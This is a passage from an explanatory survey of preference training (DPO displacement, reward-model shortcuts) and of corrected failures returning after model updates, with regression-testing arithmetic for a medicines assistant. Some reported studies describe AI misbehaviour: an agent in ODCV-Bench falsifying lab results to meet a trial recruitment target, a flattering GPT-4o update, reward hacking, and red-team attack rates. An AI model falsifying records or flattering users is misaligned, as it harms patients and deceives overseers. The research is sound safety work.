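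Other results are more reassuring. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether answers adapted to a user's stated criteria could be told apart by style alone, and also used a language model to rewrite all the answers. It concludes that reward models' preferences on this benchmark depend on meaning and persist after rewording. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), sensitivity to the writing style of particular language models accounted for only about 1% of the variance in reward rankings on average, though for individual models it was 4% to 16%. Reward models can evidently learn content, but a benchmark in which the better answer meets several of a user's criteria doesn't show that they would detect one wrong interval between doses.

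To discourage shortcuts, Ye and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss. For each suspected shortcut feature, they calculate its correlation with the reward model's scores across a batch of answers and penalise the square of that correlation. Another term accounts for how similar the two answers in a pair are on these features. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and less dependence on shortcuts in the policies trained afterwards.

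Someone still has to list the shortcuts in advance, and removing them doesn't teach the model the dosing rule. Removing them can also discard useful information about quality, because longer answers are sometimes better for what they contain. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts the optimization pressure to other biases. For a known constraint, the medicines team could instead supply violations and compliant answers in every style, so that length and warmth no longer predict compliance. To check the result, it could change only the dosing interval in compliant answers and count how often the score falls.

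### How DPO can favour a third answer

DPO, which has no separate reward model, can go wrong differently because its loss depends on how likely the chosen answer is relative to the rejected one. The loss can therefore decrease while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the probability of the chosen answer from 40% to 20% and that of the rejected answer from 30% to 2%. The chosen answer is now ten times as likely as the rejected one, up from 1.3 times. But the combined probability of all other answers has risen from 30% to 78%, and the preference pair doesn't show whether those answers are acceptable.

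This is likelihood displacement, which Cherednichenko and Klypa observed with DPO and SafeDPO. It is harmless if the probability moves to other good answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that the probability can also move to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In OLMo-1B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, and "Yes" became much more likely.

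This happens because of how a language model scores possible next words. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden embedding, and compares it with a fixed-length list for each word. In a much simplified example, each word has two numbers, one for disagreement and one for emphasis. "No" is (3, 1), "Never" is (4, 3) and "Yes" is (−3, 1). Training the model to favour "No" over "Never" pushes the hidden embedding along the difference between them, (−1, −2). Each word's score changes in proportion to how well its numbers match that direction, which is calculated by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding the results. This gives −5 for "No", −10 for "Never" and +1 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both, because the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share largely cancels out and the remaining difference happens to point towards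 "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of similarity called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen answer to get $S_w$, and do the same for the rejected answer to get $S_l$. Then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2,$$

where $\langle S_w,S_l\rangle$ is the product of the two lists, as in the example above, and $\|S_w\|^2$ is the product of $S_w$ with itself. A higher score means that the model represents the answers more similarly, and the theory predicts more displacement.

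To test the prediction, they sorted the pairs in public preference datasets by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. On the main dataset, training on groups with higher scores lowered the probability of the chosen answers more, in exactly the predicted order for all three models, while training on groups with low scores raised it. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict displacement.

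### An experiment in which refusals fell

Razin and colleagues then tried to use DPO to make two fairly safe models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the chosen answer. If both had the same label, a reward model picked between them. Over 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

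Training cut Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unsafe training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on held-out prompts were similar. A competing helpfulness goal can't explain the drop, because the training was meant only to teach refusal.

Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores made refusal rates rise instead of fall. The scores were adjusted for length so that the filter didn't simply select by length. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but keeping more brought the problem back. Adding an ordinary fine-tuning term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did.

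Pairs with two refusals, or with two answers that complied with the unsafe request, tended to have the highest CHES scores, and training on either kind alone reduced refusals. Constraint labels identify these same-verdict pairs without access to the model's internals, a use that the keep, swap and drop rules for DPO don't cover. Those rules keep a pair when both answers satisfy the constraint, but training on it could still shift probability towards a violation. Pairs whose answers get different verdicts can also be risky if the answers are otherwise alike.

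The experiment used two small models from 2024 and one set of unsafe prompts, so the size of the drop may not carry over to larger models. However, *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical issue for methods like DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute it to the structure of these methods' gradients. If they are right, careful data selection can reduce displacement but not remove it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) changes the loss instead, weakening the push against a rejected answer based on the model's current probabilities for both answers in the pair. It also describes a related "squeezing effect", in which pushing down rejected answers concentrates probability on whatever output was already most likely. If a model habitually gives bad advice on some question, that output could be another version of the same advice.

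### Wrong rankings that DPO rarely corrects

DPO can also leave the reference model's ranking errors in place. Chen and colleagues count a pair as correctly ranked if the policy gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one. They trained three models with DPO on Anthropic's public preference data. By the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum, the main run had corrected less than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Training had mostly widened the gap between the two answers in pairs that were already ranked correctly.

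Their theorem shows why a falling loss can be misleading. Let $c$ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the rejected answer is than the chosen one under the reference model. DPO ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair falls to

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

or below. Every pair starts with a loss of about 0.69. With $\beta=0.1$, a violation that was about 150 times as likely as the compliant answer ($c=5$) requires a loss of 0.47. If $c=30$, the loss has to reach 0.05. Large values of $c$ are easy to reach in long answers, because small differences in log-probability add up over many words, and the pairs that were hardest to correct were indeed much longer. An expert's edit tends to keep $c$ smaller, because the shared opening cancels.

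Training can weaken a policy's preference for a violation without reversing it. If the odds of a violation fall from 150 to 1 to only 5 to 1, that is progress, but the policy still strongly favours the violation. Chen and colleagues also don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, accuracy rose along with the share of answers that a GPT-4 judge preferred, but later it kept rising while that share fell. The experiments used older models and a single dataset.

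Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, ask when the ideal policy would rank a pair correctly at all. Write $\Delta r$ for the true score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The ideal policy favours the chosen answer only if

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$ and a score gap of 1.39, this condition fails once the reference model makes the violation four times as likely as the compliant answer. If 99% of labellers had noticed the violation and the rest had guessed, the gap would be about 5.3, and the condition would hold until the violation was 199 times as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the condition would hold up to a ratio of about a million, even with a gap of 1.39. Inattentive labelling therefore does the most damage when training also keeps the policy close to a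 reference model that favours the violation.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only when this condition holds for every pair. That seems too strong. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and training has enough labels, the minimum of the DPO loss has the same log-probability gap as the RLHF optimum whether or not the condition holds. The chosen answer won't necessarily become the more likely one under DPO, but by Yang and colleagues' own formula, the same is true of RLHF. They are right that a policy can lower the DPO loss while still favouring the rejected answer, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' results.

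Their remedy adds a margin to the DPO loss, as SafeDPO does. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general conversation, from 25.1% with DPO to 26.6%. This result doesn't show whether the remedy would reduce violations.

### When the preferred answer is the worse one

DPO can also learn a preference faithfully and break more constraints as a result. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, call this constraint drift. They compare each preference pair with a separate score for every answer, such as its length or whether it is correct. In a conflict pair, the chosen answer does worse on this score. In a matching pair, it does at least as well. Conflict pairs push the policy towards higher cost and matching pairs pull it back, so Liu and Yan estimate the balance before training with

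$$\rho=\frac{\text{total cost reduction across matching pairs}}{\text{total cost increase across conflict pairs}}.$$

A value of $\rho$ below 1 predicts drift. If each violation counts as 1 and each compliant answer as 0, $\rho$ is the ratio of correct to incorrect choices among pairs that contrast a violation with a compliant answer. With 80 correct choices in 100 such pairs, $\rho$ is 80/20, or 4, which predicts no drift. With only 44 correct, $\rho$ is 44/56, or about 0.79, and training should make violations more likely.

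Liu and Yan tested this on six datasets, four of which appear below. They measured how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct divided its probability between the two stored answers in each pair, before and after plain DPO.

| Dataset | What decides the preference | Separate criterion | Conflict pairs | $\rho$ | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness ratings | Length | 57% | 0.71 | +20 characters |
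| GSM8K (school maths) | Detail of the explanation | Correctness | 71% | 0.40 | +5.9 points in error probability |
| ARC (science questions) | A reward model's score | Correctness | 58% | 0.72 | +1.9 points in error probability |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | Safety score | 2.5% | At least 1 | −0.003 in the safety-based cost |

The maths dataset is the closest to the medicines example, because one wrong number can go unnoticed in a detailed explanation. Training on a preference for detail raised the probability of choosing the wrong answer from 36.3% to 42.2%. But Liu and Yan constructed that preference themselves, so the rise doesn't show how often people would choose the wrong explanation. A second set of results shows an increase of 12.9 points rather than 5.9, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

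Liu and Yan's method uses $\rho$ to decide how much less weight to give conflict pairs, and adjusts the DPO margin during training. On the maths data, this reduced the increase in error probability from 12.9 to 8.2 points while preserving the preference for detail. SafeDPO lowered the error probability by 35 points but lost that preference. Liu and Yan consider this a bad result because they designed their method to retain preferences. The pharmacists would probably accept the loss to enforce a rule that an answer must never break.

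There was almost no drift on the one safety dataset, but only 2.5% of its pairs were conflicts. The diagnostic can miss subtle violations because it relies on the separate score. If the scorer does not detect the short interval between two tablets, it may give both answers the same score, and the pair then adds nothing to either total. All these results come from stored answers, so a policy that shifts probability away from both answers in a pair could look fine on this measure and still generate new violations.

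### The trouble with a careful edit

When the pharmacist rewrites one sentence, tone and length hardly change, so a labeller can see exactly what they are judging and a reward model has few shortcuts to learn. But according to the findings above, DPO is most likely to move probability to a third answer when the two answers are nearly identical, as they are here.

The CHES score makes this more precise. It can be rewritten as

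$$\text{CHES}=\langle S_w,\;S_l-S_w\rangle.$$

In a minimal edit, $S_l$ and $S_w$ are almost equal, so the score is close to zero, which is the highest possible score when the two sums are equally large. An edited pair would therefore probably rank near the top of the dataset, and a filter that keeps the lowest 5% would discard the pharmacist's edits.

It is less certain whether edited pairs cause displacement. Razin and colleagues found that having few textual differences did not predict it, and they did not test expert corrections. The CHES score also counts the shared opening, which does not affect DPO's comparison. At the first word that differs, the comparison looks more like the choice between "No" and "Never". If the pair teaches the assistant to prefer "skip it" to "take it now", the displaced probability could go to "ask your pharmacist" or to "take both tonight".

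It may be safer to use the edits to train a reward model or cost model, which scores each answer separately, so lowering one answer's score doesn't automatically raise another's probability. For DPO, the team could add the fine-tuning term that prevented the drop in refusals, and pair the violation with several differently worded compliant answers as well as the edited one. It should also track the probability of the chosen answers during training. If that probability falls, pharmacists need to read a sample of new answers to find out what the model is producing instead.

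### Does marking the sentence help?

A pharmacist could also mark the sentence that breaks the rule. A ten-sentence answer with one violation would then give a cost model nine compliant examples and one violation, all in the same warm style, so the model would be less likely to associate warmth with violations. DPO could compute its loss from only the marked sentence and its replacement, so that training doesn't also make the rest of the answer less likely.

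The mark shows where the fault is, but not what should replace it. Probability taken from the marked words can go to any other continuation, so displacement is still possible. The closest evidence is Yu's agent experiment, where cutting the rejected trajectory right after the forbidden call probably helped. However, a forbidden call is much easier to locate than a wrong interval between doses.

Finer labels don't remove shortcuts either. Process reward models score each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that researchers have found a strong length bias in them, where the length of a step distorts its score. Some violations are also omissions, so there is no sentence to mark. For example, a rule may require the assistant to ask when the next tablet is due, and the assistant never asks.

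A useful trial would train three policies on the same few hundred pharmacist edits, one using whole answers, another using only the marked sentences, and a third using whole answers with the fine-tuning term. Pharmacists would then label new answers without knowing which policy produced them. They should count every violation, including kinds absent from the training pairs, because training could shift probability toward those.

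## Do corrected failures come back when a model is updated?

Suppose the pharmacists' edits stop the medicines assistant from advising double doses. A few months later, the team releases an update that covers more drugs. The update may undo the correction, and the overall violation rate may not show this.

If the old model handled a case correctly and the updated model gets it wrong, the case is a negative flip. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, brought this idea from image classification to language processing. They measured flips as a share of all test cases. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count only the cases that the old model got right:

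$$\text{negative flip rate}=\frac{\text{cases the old model got right and the new model gets wrong}}{\text{cases the old model got right}}.$$

Suppose the team runs both versions of the assistant on the same 1,000 prompts.

| | New version complies | New version violates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version complied | 935 | 15 | 950 |
| Old version violated | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

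The update repaired 25 of the 50 violations but broke 15 of the 950 cases that used to be clean, so the total fell from 50 to 40. The 15 new violations give a negative flip rate of 1.6% (or 1.5% of all prompts).

Some apparent flips happen by chance because a model samples its answers. If every prompt had a 5% chance of producing a violation, running the same model twice would produce nearly 50 apparent flips. Sheng and Lu avoid this by having each model always choose the most likely next token.

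A negative flip can also be a new failure rather than the return of a corrected one. Suppose an earlier version of the assistant failed on 60 of the 950 clean prompts until the pharmacists corrected it. If nine of the 15 flips are in this group, 15% of the corrected failures have returned, while the assistant now fails on only 0.7% of the other 890 prompts. Distinguishing returned failures from new ones requires results from before the correction, after it, and after the update.

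### Why a correction can be lost

Some cases flip even when a model is retrained with only the random seed changed, and updates in practice change much more than that. When Xie and colleagues retrained BERT, a small language model, with only a new seed, between 2.3% and 4.2% of cases flipped on four classification tasks.

Models are commonly updated by fine-tuning them on unrelated data, and two papers from 2024, one led by Qi and the other by Zhan, showed that even harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned models that gave unsafe answers to almost none of a set of harmful requests. After training on 100 harmless examples, the share of unsafe answers rose to as much as 85.7%, according to a language-model judge, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Choosing examples that conflicted least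 with the safety training helped little compared with choosing them at random.

Guo and colleagues also found that, inside the fine-tuned model, the signal for refusing still grew stronger from layer to layer, but the signal for complying appeared earlier and ended up stronger. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut the rate of unsafe answers by 50% without retraining, and a few safety examples restored refusals. Fine-tuning seems to have overridden the safety training rather than erased it, which suggests that such losses take little effort to repair once someone notices them.

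*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning on school maths, though smaller than after fine-tuning on harmful data. Both papers are about refusals. The anticoagulant rule requires correct advice instead of a refusal, so it may be either more or less fragile than refusals.

Changing the reward weights can undo part of a correction, even without new data. In the earlier example, a violation scores two points higher on reward and ten points higher on cost than a compliant answer. With $\beta=1$ and a penalty weight of 0.5, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a violation by $e^{2-5}$, which reduces a violation rate of 5% to about 0.26%. If the team doubles the weight on helpfulness for the next version and trains from the same starting point, the factor becomes $e^{4-5}$ and the violation rate is about 1.9%.

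No published experiment appears to have corrected a set of failures, changed only the reward weights, and counted how many corrections survived. Dai and colleagues' trials with fixed penalty weights come closest, but they compared separately trained models, not successive updates of one model. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said that a new reward signal had weakened the main one.

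The third cause is a new base model. Training stores a correction in the weights of one model, so a team that moves to another base has to make the correction again. When Xie and colleagues replaced BERT with ALBERT, which has a different architecture, 3.8% to 10.7% of cases flipped. This was more than with a new seed on all four tasks, but replacing BERT with RoBERTa caused fewer flips than a new seed on two of them.

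Sheng and Lu found many flips between successive releases of more recent open models, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. In the five pairs they mainly studied, average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on a set of programming problems, each new model failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved, or at least 8% of them. Neither experiment began by correcting a known failure, so the results don't measure how often corrected failures come back.

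### Comparing successive versions

Developers rarely disclose exactly what changed between two commercial models, but outsiders can run both on the same tests. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) does this with ODCV-Bench, a set of 40 simulated workplace scenarios. Each gives an agent rules to follow and a performance target that gives it a reason to break them. In one scenario, an agent has to recruit 50 eligible patients for a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualify. One model rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

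Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors. Each scenario has two versions, one that orders the agent to reach a target and one that only describes the pressure to reach it, so each model has 80 runs. Up to four language models score each run from 0 to 5, and a median of 3 or more counts as a violation.

| Family | Versions | Old rate | New rate | Change in points (95% interval) |
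|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 4.1 to 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 (+11.3 to +34.8) |
| GPT | 5.1 to 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 (+4.9 to +26.2) |
| Qwen, small | 3-30B to 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 (−11.8 to +21.2) |
| Kimi K2 | 0905 to 2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 (−11.2 to +15.0) |
| Claude Opus | 4.5 to 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
| GLM | 4.6 to 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 (−20.0 to +9.3) |
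| MiniMax M | 2 to 2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 (−15.0 to +1.8) |
| Qwen, large | 3-Max to 3.6-Max | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 (−22.3 to +9.6) |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 to 3.1 | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 (−26.0 to +2.3) |

The rate fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than chance would explain. Average severity fell clearly for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. The judges mostly agreed (alpha 0.81), but no person checked their scores.

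The totals also show that some flips must have occurred. Grok 4.1 committed violations in 32 of its 80 runs (a count inferred from the published rate), and Grok 4.20 did so in 49 of 78. At least 17 of Grok 4.20's violations therefore occurred in runs that Grok 4.1 had handled safely. By the same reasoning, at least 11 of GPT-5.5's 17 violations were flips. When the violation rate falls, the totals don't establish a minimum number of flips, though some may still have occurred. These totals also don't show whether a developer had ever corrected those failures.

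Li and colleagues count individual changes between two sizes of the same model. When they moved from gpt-oss-20b to gpt-oss-120b, ten of 80 runs went from safe to unsafe and four went from unsafe to safe. The overall rate shows only the net increase of six unsafe runs.

For *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), 26 professional red-teamers wrote 726 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, half of them text only and half combining text with an image. Human annotators gave 82,256 ratings of the answers from eight models, without knowing which model had written which answer.

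| Older and newer model | Attack success, older | Attack success, newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9% | 19% |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% |

The GPT average combines two opposite changes. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the success rate rose from 9% to 27% for attacks with an image and fell from 30% to 26% for text-only attacks. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often, which may explain part of the increase.

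Seventeen annotators rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, so part of the change could come from the raters. Stricter raters in the second group can't be the whole explanation, because they should have raised all four rates. The paper's main text also gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than the appendix figures used here, so the direction of those two changes is more certain than their size. Ford and colleagues report average rates and don't count the prompts whose results changed between versions.

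### Weaknesses that return in generated code

Programs can check the security of code more consistently than people or language models can. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models from seven families, with three successive releases per family. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 programming tasks. One set of tests checked whether the code worked, and another attacked it to see whether it was secure.

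Security improved on average, and in every family the newest release wrote more working, secure code than the first. Among OpenAI's flagship models, roughly 31% of GPT-4o's solutions worked but were insecure, compared with 10% of GPT-5's and 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Eval injection, in which a program runs text from a user as code, had almost disappeared from Gemini 2.5 Pro's output but came back in Gemini 3.1 Pro's, so this type of weakness did return after being corrected. Out-of-bounds reads, in which a program reads memory beyond the end of its data, were absent from GPT-4o's working solutions but appeared in those of OpenAI's newest models, so this failure was new among the OpenAI releases tested.

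A third example suggests how greater ability can create violations. For one kind of search task, older models wrote a plain text search. The newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek instead treated the user's search text as a pattern with its own commands, which lets an attacker overload the computer.

These results are grouped by type of weakness, with an average of about four tasks per type. Santos de Moura and colleagues measure weaknesses only among programs that work, so a newer model could look less secure on some type because it now solves harder tasks that its predecessor failed completely. Nobody outside Google knows whether its developers deliberately corrected eval injection or it became rarer for some other reason.

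### Following individual corrected answers

*Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tracks individual corrections, but the corrected failures are wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about images, not constraint violations. Fine-tuning a small Qwen model corrected its answers to 57 of 5,626 answerable questions. Zhang then compared ways of teaching the corrected model to choose "none of the above" when a question has no valid answer.

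One method, which trains the model further, broke 62 correct answers and fixed 41 wrong ones, so accuracy fell by only 0.37 percentage points. But the broken answers included 17 of the 57 that had been newly corrected, or 30%. The other 45 were on questions the model had answered correctly all along. If it had been right on at least half of the remaining questions, fewer than 2% of those correct answers broke.

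A likely reason is that the model got the newly corrected questions right by only a small margin, so a small change was enough to reverse its answers. If constraint corrections are similarly fragile, a test on a random sample of old clean cases would underestimate how many corrections an update undoes.

| Study | Change in average rate | Cases the old model handled that now fail | Corrected failures that return |
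|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Minimum implied for Grok and GPT | No |
| Ford and colleagues | Yes | Not counted | No |
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | Yes | By type of weakness | By type of weakness, cause unknown |
| Guo and colleagues | Yes | Nearly all the new unsafe answers | Not tracked |
| Sheng and Lu | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang | Yes | Yes | Yes, for image questions |

None of these studies follows individual constraint violations that an expert corrected.

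### Keeping corrections through an update

The simplest precaution is to keep the pharmacists' corrections and train on them again with every update. This looks promising because Guo and colleagues found that a few safety examples restore refusals, though they tested this after the refusals had been lost. If the team adds 500 correction pairs to 10,000 new ones, the corrections make up about 5% of the training data. The larger burden is on the pharmacists, who have to remove pairs that no longer match current guidance. They also need to look for violations in each new base model's outputs, since its mistakes may be worded differently.

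Another approach trains the new model to imitate the old one. Xie and colleagues add a penalty to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\alpha\sum_{x\in F}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $F$ contains the training cases that the new model currently gets wrong and the old one got right, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the two models' probabilities for each possible answer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Restricting the penalty to $F$ matters, because otherwise the new model would copy the old one's mistakes too.

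Averaged over seven tasks, this reduced flips from 4.31% to 2.99% when the new model was the same size and from 4.57% to 2.91% when it was larger. Average accuracy also rose, but flips increased on two tasks in the same-size update. Combining five new models by majority vote reduced flips to 1.90% in the same-size update and 3.63% in the larger one, but it requires running five models for each answer. Voting is also harder when the answers are free text.

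Several other methods change how the new model learns or combine it with the old one. Sheng and Lu mention 2024 work in which Echterhoff and colleagues trained an adapter, a small add-on, to make a new language model compatible with its predecessor. According to *RAGFlip* (2026), Schumann and colleagues proposed interpolating between old and new weights, also in 2024, which reduces flips while keeping gains from the update. Interpolation needs two models whose weights correspond, so it can't carry a correction to a base model with a different architecture.

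*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) studies image classifiers that are updated to add new categories. Adding categories shrinks the margin by which the model scores the right answer above the others, so a small shift can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The paper's method protects the margins of the old categories, but this makes the new ones harder to learn, so the method needs an extra training term to compensate.

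*RefusalGuard* protects a model's internal representation of refusals during fine-tuning on unrelated data, and reports competitive maths scores. Guo and colleagues found that two more general techniques also helped: LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and ASAM, which steers training towards solutions that small changes don't disrupt. Both gave less protection as the amount of new data grew.

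A team can also keep the old model running and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to fail. Sheng and Lu tried this with 10% of requests. In the best of their three highlighted cases, it caught 29.4% of the flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. The other two cases had no clear gain, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment might do worse.

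Zhang's method leaves the model unchanged and adds a veto. A simple classifier uses the model's output probabilities to detect when a question seems unanswerable, then replaces the answer with "none of the above". In its strictest setting, the veto preserved all 57 corrections and lost no other correct answers, while the rate of correct abstentions on unanswerable questions rose from 54.6% to 61.9%. Ordinary training on abstention reached 87.5% but lost 140 correct answers. But the veto can't fix a wrong answer to an answerable question.

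Withholding suspect answers, as suggested earlier, would give the medicines assistant a similar veto. A checker that reads only the finished text could stay in place when the base model changes, though its accuracy might change with the new model's phrasing. Zhang's classifier depends on one model's output probabilities, so a team would have to refit it for each new base model.

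## Does regression testing catch failures that come back?

Training on its corrections again with every update doesn't tell the medicines team whether the model still follows them. To find out, the team can keep the cases in which pharmacists confirmed a violation and rerun them on each new version. Software engineers call this regression testing, and they call the saved cases a regression suite. Ordinary programs usually give the same output for the same input, so one run per case is enough. A language model needs repeated runs because it can pass a case 199 times and fail it on the next run.

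### From a labelled violation to a test

A constraint label already contains the prompt and the rule. The team has to add the rest.

| Part of the test | For the double-dose rule |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The patient's message, with the instructions and patient record the assistant had at the time |
| Rule | Never advise two anticoagulant tablets within the stated number of hours |
| Pass criterion | The answer keeps the rule and tells the patient when to take the next tablet |
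| Number of runs | 600, spread over many wordings of the question |
| Threshold | Block the update if a pharmacist confirms one violation |

Without the second half of the pass criterion, an assistant that referred every patient to a human would pass. The suite also needs permitted cases, such as a patient whose prescription is for two tablets at a time. The runs should use the live service's sampling settings, because tests can miss rare violations if the model always picks the most likely next token, as Angell and colleagues' repeated sampling showed.

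A pharmacist who spends half a minute per answer would need five hours to check 600 answers against this one rule. A grader can screen them first and send the pharmacist only the suspicious ones. If the grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, the pharmacist will have to read about six of those.

### How many runs are enough?

If a failure has returned with violation rate $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent runs is

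$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Violation rate | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 45% |

A double-dose error that returns at its old rate of 0.5% would probably not appear in 100 runs. The team needs about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

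A regression test can find no violations even when a failure has come back. If the true violation rate were 1%, 300 runs would still produce no violations about 5% of the time. So 300 clean runs show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 1%, which is twice the rate that led the pharmacists to correct the assistant.

These figures assume that someone recognises every violation. If the grader misses a share $m$ of them, the chance of detection falls to

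$$1-\big(1-p(1-m)\big)^n.$$

If the grader misses half the violations, the chance of detecting the failure in 600 runs falls from 95% to 78%, and the team would need about 1,200 runs to get back to 95%. At the 83% miss rate in Kruthof's study of research proposals, the chance with 600 runs would be only 40%.

The chance of catching a failure also depends on how the team spreads its runs over prompts. Suppose the updated assistant advises a double dose half the time on 1% of wordings and never on the others, so the overall rate is 0.5%. One run on each of 600 wordings has a 95% chance of exposing the failure, but ten runs on each of 60 wordings have only a 45% chance, because the 60 will often include none of the wordings that trigger it.

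The patient's original message is still worth testing separately, with several runs. If the assistant gave the wrong advice in 20% of its answers to that message before the correction, 14 runs would be enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the failure if it returned at the same rate.

The threshold in the first table is strict. If the current assistant still breaks the rule in 0.05% of answers, an update with the same violation rate would have a 26% chance of causing a false alarm by producing at least one violation in 600 runs. Blocking an update only after two violations would reduce false alarms to about 4%, but it would also reduce the chance of detecting a return to 0.5% from 95% to 80%. For a serious rule, it is probably better to keep the strict threshold and sample more answers after an alarm.

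Comparing the two versions directly takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, the team would need roughly 3,000 runs of each version.

### One failed case or a worse slice?

A large test suite produces false alarms even when each test is reliable. If each of 200 tests has a 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless updates would fail at least one test.

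Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found a further reason not to judge an update by single cases. They asked five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family to classify comments and discussions as toxic or not, using four prompts and two labelled public datasets. They treated each pair of models as an update. On average, 10.9% of classifications went from correct to wrong. Even when overall accuracy improved, at least one correct answer was lost 87.9% of the time, so a rule that blocked a release for any lost answer would stop almost every update.

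Overall accuracy was no better as a test because it didn't show where the losses occurred. Among GitHub discussions, toxic ones made up 42.5% of the data but 90% of the lost answers. Severe toxicity accounted for 54.1% of the toxic discussions but 66.7% of the losses among them.

Ma and colleagues therefore recommend testing slices, which are groups of related cases. A slice fails when its combined result worsens by more than a set amount. The models they studied are long out of date, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but the argument doesn't depend on those percentages.

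For the pharmacists, a slice could contain 30 prompts about missed anticoagulant doses, with 20 runs of each. If the violation rate is 0.5% on every prompt, any one prompt has a 90% chance of showing no violations, while the whole slice has a 95% chance of showing at least one. But the slice's violation rate is an average, so one prompt could go from never failing to always failing while the other 29 improve. The team should therefore look at the worst prompt as well as the total.

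The recommendation also needs adjusting for a rule that must never be broken. Developers of a toxicity classifier can accept some new mistakes in exchange for fixing others. But when a pharmacist confirms that the assistant has advised a double dose, the team should investigate that case even if overall performance on the slice has improved.

### Choosing which slices to run

Running every case hundreds of times for every update is expensive, so a team may want to start with the slices most likely to have become worse. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of choosing them on 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and unit tests run the code and check its output to determine whether the fix works.

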